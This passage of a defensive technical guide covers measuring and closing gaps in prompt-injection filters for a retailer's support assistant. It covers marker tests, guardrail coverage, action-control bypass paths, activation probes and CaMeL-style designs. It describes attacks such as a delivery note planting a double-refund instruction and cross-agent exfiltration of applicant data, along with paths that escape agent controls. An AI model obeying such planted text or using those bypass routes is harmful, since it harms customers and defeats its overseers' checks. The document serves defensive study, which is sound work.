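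A company that runs its own model can get an exact record of what the model reads. vLLM, a widely used program for running models, can return the ID of every token in the prompt after applying the chat template, as its *No More Retokenization Drift* explains. The tester can then convert these IDs back to text and search it. vLLM's *Renderer APIs* also lists endpoints that render a request without running the model, which can be used for testing. The tester should render with the production software and settings, because the vLLM project notes that different programs can use different templates for the same Llama model.

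With a hosted model, the nearest equivalent is a copy of the outgoing request. In *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, Han (2026) sent agents' requests through a gateway that saved each one verbatim, with the time and the model's name. The agent could not change or suppress these copies. They also included the labels that the agent's software had put around outside text, which a log kept earlier in the process might lack.

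Asking the model to repeat the markers is much less reliable. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) tested tools that detect system prompt leaks by looking for a marker in the model's replies. Vigil detected no leaks even after the researchers modified it, and Rebuff succeeded on only a few samples. A model that repeats a random string must have received it, but failure to repeat the string doesn't show whether the model received it.

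### Cases to include

A single short question tests only the simplest case. The retailer should also run these:

| Case | Where the markers go | What the test can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Long input | Every 500 tokens through a long delivery note | The point where the filter stops reading |
| Later turn | The first message, followed by two harmless questions | A filter that reads only the newest message |
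| Handoff | A tool result that the triage agent receives | A refund agent whose filter never reads the history |
| Other endpoints | The full set, sent through every address and upload method | A route with no filter |
| Disabled filter | The full set, with the filter turned off | Another component that does the blocking |

If the filter receives only the first 20 of the 40 numbered markers in the long delivery note, it stopped reading somewhere between 10,000 and 10,500 tokens. A filter that splits the note into pieces will receive all 40, so the tester should also check which markers arrived together. If the filter accepts patterns, the tester can do this with a rule that matches only when two particular markers are in the same piece of text.

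Tests should cover the streaming version of each call. AWS's streaming call, for instance, has a mode that sends the customer the answer while the guardrail is still checking it.

The run with the filter disabled should take place in a test environment. All flags from that filter should disappear. If they don't, the tester has turned off the wrong component or is reading old logs. If something still blocks a marker, the block in the normal run can't be attributed to the filter.

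*ChannelGuard* (2026) makes a similar comparison for groups of cooperating models, with and without the provider's own filter. In its tool and memory attacks, Llama leaked nothing even without ChannelGuard's defence, while Qwen leaked eight times in 150 runs. The absence of leaks from Llama with the defence on would therefore have been no evidence that the defence worked.

### Running the test after every change

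Developers use regression tests to check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. The retailer can do the same with markers by storing the expected result for each one and comparing it with the new result. It should run the tests before each release, on a fixed schedule, and whenever it reopens the specification.

The test should fail if what the filter received differs in any way from the specification, even if the difference is an improvement. For example, if the filter starts to read order records after an upgrade, the specification is out of date.

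A permanent test customer with a test order makes the runs repeatable, but the markers should be new each time. LiteLLM can skip text it has already scanned, so an old marker might never reach the filter again. An old marker could also make last week's log entry look like today's result.

A single run can miss an occasional filter failure. If the filter skips 1% of requests at random, one run has a 1% chance of revealing the problem, while 300 runs have a 95% chance. The retailer could run the full set of cases at each release and send a single marked request every few minutes between releases.

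### Bedrock's coverage count

Amazon's guardrail can report part of this measurement. When a developer turns on tracing, the response gives the number of characters the guardrail checked and a total. In AWS's sample, the guardrail checked 39 of 72 characters, or 54%.

These numbers match the earlier example with one marked sentence. "Create a playlist of heavy metal songs." has 39 characters, and the unmarked "Only answer with a list of songs." has 33. The trace contains only the counts, so the developer has to work out which text the guardrail skipped.

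The count also doesn't show which checks ran on the 39 characters. According to the usage figures in the same sample, only the forbidden-topic check ran, so no attack detector had scanned the characters that the trace labels "guarded".

The sample has no tool results, so it is unclear whether the total includes them. If it doesn't, the guardrail could report 100% coverage while skipping a whole order record. A developer can check by sending two requests that differ only in the length of a tool result, say by 1,000 characters. If the total doesn't rise by 1,000, the developer should calculate the percentage from the rendered prompt instead. Lengthening an unmarked system prompt in the same way would show whether the guardrail reads it.

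In the sample, the 33 unread characters pose little risk because the developer wrote them. If a seller had written them, the score would still be 54%. A more useful measure weights the text by who can write it:

C = Σ w·r / Σ w·n

The sums are over channels. For each channel, n is the amount of its text in the rendered prompt, r is how much of that text the filter received, and w is a weight for the risk that an outsider wrote it. The table applies this to the support assistant, counting tokens instead of characters. The last column uses w = 1 for retrieved documents and tool results and w = 0 for everything else.

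| Filter | All text | Channels open to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-box filter | 0.2% | 0% |
| Bedrock guardrail with nothing marked | 61.1% | 60% |
| The same guardrail with the system prompt marked | 68.1% | 60% |
| Nothing marked, and the help-page search turned into a tool | 35.0% | 0% |

Marking the system prompt raises the plain share by seven points but covers no more of the outsiders' channels. After the search is turned into a tool, the guardrail reads nothing from those channels, even though the plain share of 35% suggests partial protection.

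Weights of 0 and 1 are crude. The conversation history deserves some weight because a customer may have pasted a courier's email into it, but any exact figure would be a guess. The retailer should keep the result for each channel beside the total, because even a weighted share of 99% can hide a serious gap if the missing 1% is always the end of a long delivery note.

### guardscope's test of agent actions

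Vendors' own logs are incomplete evidence because a filter can't log text it never received. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) avoids this problem in a test of which agent actions, such as tool calls and file writes, a control checks. The test doesn't cover what the model reads.

Toyoda and colleagues list 15 paths by which an agent's action can take effect, such as calling a tool server over the network, starting another program, or scheduling a job for later. They compare eight designs, including one with no control. The most far-reaching control is in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which programs must go through to open files and network connections.

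| Where the control sits | Paths it should check, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| No control | 0 |
| Gateway for networked tool servers | 1 |
| The same gateway, with direct network connections blocked | 1 |
| As above, with local tool servers also behind the gateway | 3 |
| The agent software's own permission system | 5 |
| Permission system and gateway together | 5 |
| Policy engine inside the agent software | 5 |
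| Kernel | 13 |

These counts come from analysing the designs and leave out paths where the result depends on the setup. The guardscope software tests the counts by replaying 15 fixed actions through a real agent program. The replay uses no language model, so every run performs the same actions.

Each run begins with a readiness check. The software issues an action that the control must refuse, and continues only once the control has refused it and logged the refusal. Without this step, a control that had started but wasn't yet enforcing its policy would appear to have coverage gaps.

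A separate sensor in the kernel records the actions that occur, and the control under test can't choose what is recorded or change the record. If the sensor records an action for which the control has no decision, the action bypassed the control. If the control reports a refusal, the software confirms that the action is missing from the kernel record. The software therefore doesn't have to rely on the control's own reports of what was checked or stopped.

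Five paths escape every design below the kernel:

- file and network operations that a tool carries out directly
- requests to a helper program on the same machine
- jobs that the agent hands to a scheduler
- processes that keep running after the tool call ends
- requests that a tool server sends back to the agent

No combination of those designs checks these five paths. Adding a gateway to the permission system gives more detail about a tool call, such as the headers of the network request, but covers no additional paths in the analysis. This is less certain for some of the remaining paths. Toyoda and colleagues say that in some setups a gateway can check a tool that calls another tool, but they list this path as unchecked when the gateway is combined with the permission system.

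The kernel run shows that a real product can check fewer actions than its position in the system allows. All 15 actions used paths that a kernel control should be able to check, but the tested product, ActPlane, checked only seven, allowing six and stopping one. It missed all seven tool calls and one network message because it had no hooks, or interception points, for them. It also failed to load on two of the three kernel versions tested, so an operating system update is another good reason to repeat a test.

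The permission system with a gateway also checked seven of the 15 actions, but these were the seven tool calls that ActPlane missed. Together the two controls would have checked 14 of the 15, which a company could not tell from their scores alone.

The 15 actions used only four of the 15 paths, so the results for the other 11 come from analysis. "Checked" means only that an action reached the control, which could still allow a harmful action if its policy were badly written. The kernel run had only one confirmed refusal, which is little evidence of how well ActPlane would stop attacks.

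### Using the method for inputs

The same approach works for a model's inputs if the rendered prompt takes the place of the kernel record.

| guardscope | Input test |
|---|---|
| An action on one path | A marker in one channel |
| The control's record of its decision | The text the filter received |
| The kernel record | The rendered prompt |
| An action the control must refuse | A marker the filter must flag |

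The retailer would replay saved search results and order records so that each run contains the same text. It would first send the marker that the filter must flag, and stop the test if the filter did not flag it, because a broken filter would look like a gap in every channel. When the filter reports blocking a marker, the tester should confirm that the marker is missing from the rendered prompt, since the application may have included it anyway.

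A rendered prompt is in one way better evidence than a kernel record, because it shows the text itself, while a kernel record shows only that a program opened a file. A tester who has both the rendered prompt and the text the filter received can compare whole passages as well as markers. This would reveal an invoice whose marker reached both the filter and the model but whose prices differed between the two versions.

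The method works less well when a provider hides the rendered prompt. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026), a study of how providers charge for tokens, points out that customers of hosted models see only the reply and the reported token usage. A copy of the outgoing request can show that the filter missed an order record, but not what the provider added or changed before the model ran.

The token-count comparison described earlier can reveal such additions. *AgentProv* (2026) counts tokens locally with the model's published chat template, and identifies nine endpoints with a constant surplus as having hidden prompts. Repeating the comparison with prompts of different lengths helps identify fixed hidden text, which adds the same number of tokens each time. However, a closed model's provider may not publish the template.

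Some providers disclose how many tokens they add to a request. Anthropic says it added a system prompt of 346 or 313 tokens, depending on the settings, when a request to Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, included tools. If the provider's documentation accounted for 346 of the roughly 510 tool-related tokens in the earlier example, about 164 would remain unexplained.

The retailer can test some hosted tools from outside. It could put a marker on one of its own web pages, have the provider's search tool fetch the page, and ask the model to quote it. If the model repeats the marker and the filter has no record of it, there is a gap. If the model doesn't repeat it, the result is "unknown". The retailer can't put a marker in text that the provider writes itself, so that row of the coverage matrix remains "unknown".

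## Ways to close the gap and what they cost

Suppose a marker test shows that the retailer's filters never receive the courier's delivery note. The retailer can check each channel as text arrives, check the whole prompt just before the model reads it, or monitor the model's internal activity. It can also limit what the model may do after reading outsiders' text, which reduces the harm hostile text can do but doesn't detect it.

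### Checking each channel as text arrives

The most direct remedy is to run a filter on each piece of text when it enters the context. The support assistant's application would check the customer's message, the help pages when the search returns them, the order record when the lookup finishes, and tool definitions when it loads them. This closes the gaps left by skipped request fields and by filters that run only at the start of a task. Each text needs only one check, however often the model rereads it.

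The retailer can also set different rules for each source, since a request to send money is normal from a customer but not in a delivery note.

Checking texts separately can miss an attack that is spread over several of them. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) points out that each part may look harmless until the model combines them. A filter may also need to know what the user asked for. In one of the paper's examples, a document contains the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." The agent should treat this sentence as content if the user wants a summary, but it is a legitimate command if the user has told the agent to carry out the document's instructions. A filter that receives only the document can't tell which case applies.

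Ordinary business text causes false alarms, but better training data can remove many of them. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier on tool results. It flagged 81% of harmless notices that had the same formatting as an attack. After they added similar harmless notices and attack-free conversations to its training data, it flagged 4%.

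The alarm threshold also needs to be tuned for each application. Kale and Vishwanath tested the classifier on applications that were new to it. When they set the threshold using each application's own traffic, the classifier caught 87% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. With a threshold carried over from the training applications, it caught 38%. The retailer should therefore set the threshold using its own order records.

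### The price in refused requests

In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) measured how many legitimate requests an input filter rejects. Jev is a model that returns a probability in answer to a developer's question, such as whether a prompt is harmful. They used Jev to protect Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small chat model, and tested it on 720 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about choking an opponent in judo.

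| Setup | Harmful prompts answered | Safe prompts not answered |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| Jev blocks prompts that score 0.5 or more | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Jev blocks prompts that score 0.9 or more, and reviews answers to those between 0.3 and 0.9 | 5.6% | 4.0% |

If 1% of requests were harmful and these rates held, the simple filter would refuse about 13 more safe requests for every harmful prompt it stopped the model from answering. The tiered setup would refuse about four more, and Jev would have to review an answer for only 8.1% of the test prompts. The safe prompts came from a benchmark designed to provoke wrong refusals, so a shop would probably see fewer of them.

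The benefit could be smaller too. The unprotected model has only 1.5 billion parameters and answered most of the harmful prompts, so the filter had a lot to prevent. The researchers counted a reply as an answer if it was not blank, contained none of 14 refusal phrases and got past Jev. One of them read 40 of the unprotected model's answers to harmful prompts and found that six were safe.

Jev also made errors when reviewing answers. It blocked 13, and a manual check found that six of them were safe. Jev had received the answers without the questions, which may explain some of these mistakes. All the tests used single prompts with no documents, tool results or earlier turns, so they show the drawbacks of a filter on the chat box but are weak evidence about one on order records.

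### Checking the whole prompt

A filter that receives the rendered prompt can read all its text, including earlier turns, handoffs and any channel missing from the specification. It can also connect the customer's question with the courier's note. The text still has to fit in the filter's inspection window, and a text filter can't read photos or audio.

The main drawback is that the filter has to check the whole prompt again before every model call. Suppose the support assistant starts with 14,240 tokens and makes ten tool calls, each adding a 3,000-token result. The filter then checks eleven prompts totaling about 322,000 tokens. If it checked each text only once, as it arrived, it would process about 44,000. A filter built on a chat model can avoid much of the repeated work by caching its computations for the part of the prompt that hasn't changed.

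Legitimate system instructions can also look like attacks. The retailer's system prompt might tell the model to ignore requests for other customers' details and never reveal its instructions. Either command would be suspicious in a delivery note. Markers in the rendered prompt separate the developer's text from the rest, but a filter trained on single messages may not use them. The retailer could exclude its fixed system prompt from the check, as long as it separately checks any customer details the application inserts there.

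Providers of hosted models usually don't return the rendered prompt, so their customers can check only the request they send. That request doesn't include the provider's additions, hosted tool results or text extracted from attached files.

### How extra text changes a filter's verdict

Reading more text can make a filter less consistent. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with five language models used as filters: three versions of Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. Each filter judged 6,795 harmful questions twice, first without added text and then with the five best-matching documents from English Wikipedia. Adding retrieved documents to a model's prompt is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The documents were harmless, so a consistent filter would give the same verdict both times.

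On average, the filters changed their verdict on 10.9% of the questions, with individual filters ranging from 3% to 24%. In about 72% of the changes, the filter caught the question alone but missed it when the documents were present. The share of harmful questions that the filters missed rose by about seven percentage points.

She and her colleagues also collected 54,179 answers from eight chat models. They had each filter judge every answer twice, once with the question alone and once with the question and documents. Verdicts changed in 8.4% of cases. The researchers read 150 of the changed verdicts, and 64% of those had changed for the worse. The smaller gpt-oss model was the second most consistent filter on questions but the least consistent on answers.

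Adding one document changed many verdicts, and adding up to ten had little further effect. Random documents changed verdicts too. The researchers suggest that the filters may associate informative prose with safety, or default to "safe" when the input is complicated. Their test with 1,569 safe questions supports this. The filters changed about 14% of their verdicts, but only a third of those changes were for the worse. Most of the others removed a false alarm.

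Two attempted fixes helped only slightly:

- More reasoning reduced the larger gpt-oss model's changes by about 0.5 percentage points on questions and 1.5 on answers. The smaller model ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases, so an operator would also have to decide whether those checks fail open or closed.
- Telling the filters to ignore the documents reduced changes for three of the five on questions and for all five on answers. But for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining changes on questions was for the worse.

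All the documents were harmless, so the study doesn't show whether these filters can find an instruction planted in one. It does suggest how much detection the retailer might lose by combining the customer's question with everything else. In the earlier invented example, 20% of hostile text arrives in the customer's message, so a seven-point drop in detection there lowers overall detection by 1.4 points. Covering the documents and tool results raised overall detection by 56 points. Detection in those channels could also fall, but probably not by enough to cancel the gain. The retailer can avoid the loss on customers' questions by also checking them separately, as it does now.

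Giving a filter more text to read can also improve it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) replaced separate filters for questions and answers with one that reads each answer together with its question. Testers who tried to break the safeguards found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the old system and two in 226,000 on the new one. The new system's rate was about half the old one's, although two findings are too few for a precise comparison. The new filter used about 50% more computing power.

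The two studies' results probably differ because of what the extra text contributed. A filter may need the question to interpret a coded or ambiguous answer, but it didn't need Wikipedia text to recognise a harmful question. An operator should therefore add the context that a judgement depends on, and test whether any other context makes the filter worse.

### Reading the model's activations

A probe gets its input from the model's internal state, so nobody has to decide which text to send it. As a model processes a prompt, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. In a typical chat model, the activations at each token can depend on everything before it. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights, adds them up and converts the total to a probability:

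p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Any skipped field, unmarked document or hidden provider text that reaches the model can affect h, so a probe can cover channels missing from the specification.

Khatri and colleagues used a six-layer network as their probe instead of a linear one. It takes 4,096 activations from the Llama model's final layer. On AEGIS 2.0, a public AI safety dataset, the probe had an F1 score of 83.5%. Two conventional filters, each more than 500 times the probe's size, scored 81.9% and 77.3%. On another dataset, BeaverTails, the probe scored 82.7% and the best conventional filter scored 89.9%.

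Their probe took less than a millisecond, while the model typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds to generate text. The two run at the same time, so the probe adds almost no delay.

Anthropic has tested a probe against people trying to defeat it. Anthropic's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more compute. In the newer system, a linear probe monitors every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate filter. The final score for those exchanges weights the probe and the filter roughly equally. Together they use about one fortieth as much compute as the filter that reads every question and answer together.

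During a month-long trial on real traffic, this system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal. Testers found one serious weakness in about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, but no universal jailbreak, defined here as a single method of getting detailed answers to all eight forbidden test questions.

These results are strong for a filter that adds so little overhead, but they concern users seeking information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They don't show how well the system would detect an instruction in a courier's note.

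### Why probes still miss attacks

A probe can have access to everything the model reads and still misclassify a prompt. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They then put similar requests into very long prompts filled with computer code.

| How the probe combines information from the tokens | Long attacks missed |
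|---|---|
| Averages over the whole prompt | 99% |
| Gives some tokens more weight than others | 88% |
| Takes the highest weighted average from any ten-token window | 3% |

Averaging hides a short request in a very long prompt, just as it hides one bad window among many. The windowed probe mostly solved this problem, but it missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a filter, missed 21%. Google has since started using probes with Gemini, though Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

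A probe can also learn the wrong signal. Kale and Vishwanath trained probes on six open models to detect instructions planted in tool results. On the standard test, a classifier that didn't use the model matched most of the probes' performance with only seven numbers, including how far the conversation had gone and how long the tool result was. In the test data, planted text tended to arrive at predictable points and made the results longer.

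The standard probes still flagged a median of 80% of conversations after the researchers removed the attacks and changed nothing else. Training with matched harmless examples cut this to 17%. With a stricter threshold, the retrained probes caught a median of 95% of successful attacks in familiar applications and 82% in new ones.

False alarms take up a lot of time if each one triggers a slower check. Kale and Vishwanath estimate that, at one second per check, the better training data would reduce this time from 88 hours to 21 per million tool results. They didn't test against attackers who try to manipulate the activations.

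A company needs access to the model's internals to use a probe, so customers of closed models depend on the provider. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) suggests that they could instead process the same conversation with a small open model and probe that. Its experiments did this with Qwen3-8B on conversations produced by other models. But developers would have to choose what the application sends to the small model, which would bring back the coverage gap.

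### Limiting what the model can do

The retailer's cap on refunds works whether or not a filter has read the text that caused the refund. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, introduced in 2025, applies similar protection to an agent's whole task. It builds on an earlier proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to separate the model that plans actions from the one that reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how CaMeL works:

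1. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. It doesn't read untrusted text.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs information from untrusted text, a quarantined model with no tools extracts it.
4. The interpreter stores the information with labels that record where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or blocks the call.

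Suppose a customer asks for a refund if the courier has confirmed that a kettle arrived broken. The plan fetches the order, has the quarantined model extract "damaged" or "not damaged" from the delivery note, and issues one refund if the answer is "damaged". An instruction in the note to pay twice can't add a second refund to the plan. But a false statement in the note that the kettle was damaged could still lead the model to answer "damaged" and trigger the refund.

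CaMeL doesn't close the coverage gap, because its quarantined model still reads unfiltered text. A planted instruction could make that model return a false summary. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, so it needs a separate filter to block harmful requests. Chang and colleagues point out that defences that depend on labelling sources can also fail when a hostile message comes from a trusted colleague, or when an agent saves a planted instruction to memory and later treats it as trusted.

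### CaMeL's successors

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that an attack can pass between agents even if each one uses CaMeL. In their demonstration, one agent reads a database of job applicants, a second summarises the results, and a third sends the summary to a colleague. The third agent treats the second's entire message, including the summary, as a trusted request. An instruction planted in the database caused the third agent to email the applicants' details to an outsider as well.

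The retailer's two-agent assistant could have the same weakness if the triage agent quoted the tracking notes in its reason for a handoff. Peters-Gill and colleagues' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. Its interpreter blocks any instruction to another agent that contains information from a tool.

Across five models, each tested on 949 attack cases, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accounted for most of the successful attacks. No attack worked on GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so this test can't measure how much protection the design adds to that model.

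CaMeLoT finds some problems before the agent acts. It converts the plan into a map of possible paths, and software called a model checker searches them for violations of the company's rules. One rule might require staff to approve any large refund. If a path breaks the rule, the privileged model receives that path as feedback and revises the plan. CaMeL alone would run the earlier steps before reaching the forbidden call. CaMeLoT simplifies loops to make the search manageable, so it can also reject some safe plans.

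The main drawback of these designs is that agents complete fewer tasks. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests on multi-step professional work, running CaMeL on each agent lowered success rates by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered them by another 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 for the strongest two. The privileged model must write its plan before any tool has run, so developers also have to document exactly what each tool returns. Some tasks are hard to plan this way. For example, an assistant investigating a lost parcel may need to read the tracking notes before it can decide what to look up next.

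### Better screening or tighter limits

Chang and colleagues compared several defences on 40 office tasks, each containing a planted instruction. They wrote the instructions to relate closely to the user's task and to change the content of an action rather than the choice of tool. The defences included PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove planted instructions, and DeBERTa, a small classifier.

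| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 2.5% | 27.5% |
| PromptArmor | 7.5% | 90% |
| DeBERTa | 7.5% | 40% |

Without a defence, 17.5% of the attacks succeeded. CaMeL stopped only two more attacks than PromptArmor, and the agent completed 25 fewer tasks with CaMeL. The extra security would not be worth that loss for an assistant that only answers questions. It might be for an agent that can transfer large sums, although 40 cases are too few to establish the difference in security.

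Recent models have also become better at ignoring planted instructions without a separate filter. VentureBeat reported early in 2026 that, without safeguards, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against the later Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

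This progress strengthens the case for screening, because a filter needs to catch fewer attacks if the model ignores most of those that get through. But even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of attacks, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Attackers also choose their methods and can keep trying. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, a view David C shares. People who favour limiting the model's actions argue that a company shouldn't give a model powers that are safe only if every attack fails.

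A simple formula shows how the two approaches fit together:

L = N·(1 − R)·q·v

L is the expected loss, N is the number of hostile texts that arrive, and R is again the share that filters catch. q is the chance that the model obeys a text that gets through, and v is the average loss each time it does.

Suppose 1,000 hostile texts arrive, filters catch 75%, the model obeys 2% of the rest, and each successful attack costs £600. The expected loss is £3,000. Raising the catch rate to 95% reduces the loss to £600. Requiring staff approval for refunds above £50 instead reduces it to at most £250. Using both measures reduces it to at most £50.

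Attackers can lower R and raise q by changing what they write, but they can't change a refund limit that ordinary code enforces. That is a good reason to put firm limits on payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, even if the filter performs well. Those limits don't prevent false answers or harmful advice, so the retailer still needs to screen what the assistant says. A full CaMeL design makes most sense where one mistaken action could do serious damage and the agent can plan its work in advance.

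### Matching the remedy to the gap

| Cause of the gap | Most suitable remedy | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The filter skips tool results or other request fields | Check those fields as they arrive | Instructions spread across several texts |
| The filter reads only the newest message | Check the whole prompt or full conversation; compressing it costs less but is less reliable | Repeated checking and less consistent verdicts |
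| The filter doesn't run after a tool call or handoff | Check at that step, or limit the agent's actions if the platform can't | Detection failures, or false answers if there is no check |
| The input is too long | Use a filter with a longer window, or a probe tested on long prompts; splitting the text adds false alarms | Single hostile sentences in long documents |
| The check fails or times out | Disable risky tools until it finishes | Delays, and unchecked answers if the assistant keeps running |
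| The filter and model receive different versions of a file | Convert it once and send the result to both, or use a probe | Detection failures |
| The provider adds text or runs hosted tools | Limit actions, and ask what the provider's own filters cover | Text that the customer can't inspect |

The retailer uses a hosted model, so it can't build its own probe or read the final prompt. It could start by checking order records as they arrive and enforcing refund limits in code. Both changes are fairly cheap, and together they address its most urgent gap, the delivery note. It could also check the complete outgoing request before any model call that can use the refund tool, and skip that check when the assistant can only search the help pages.
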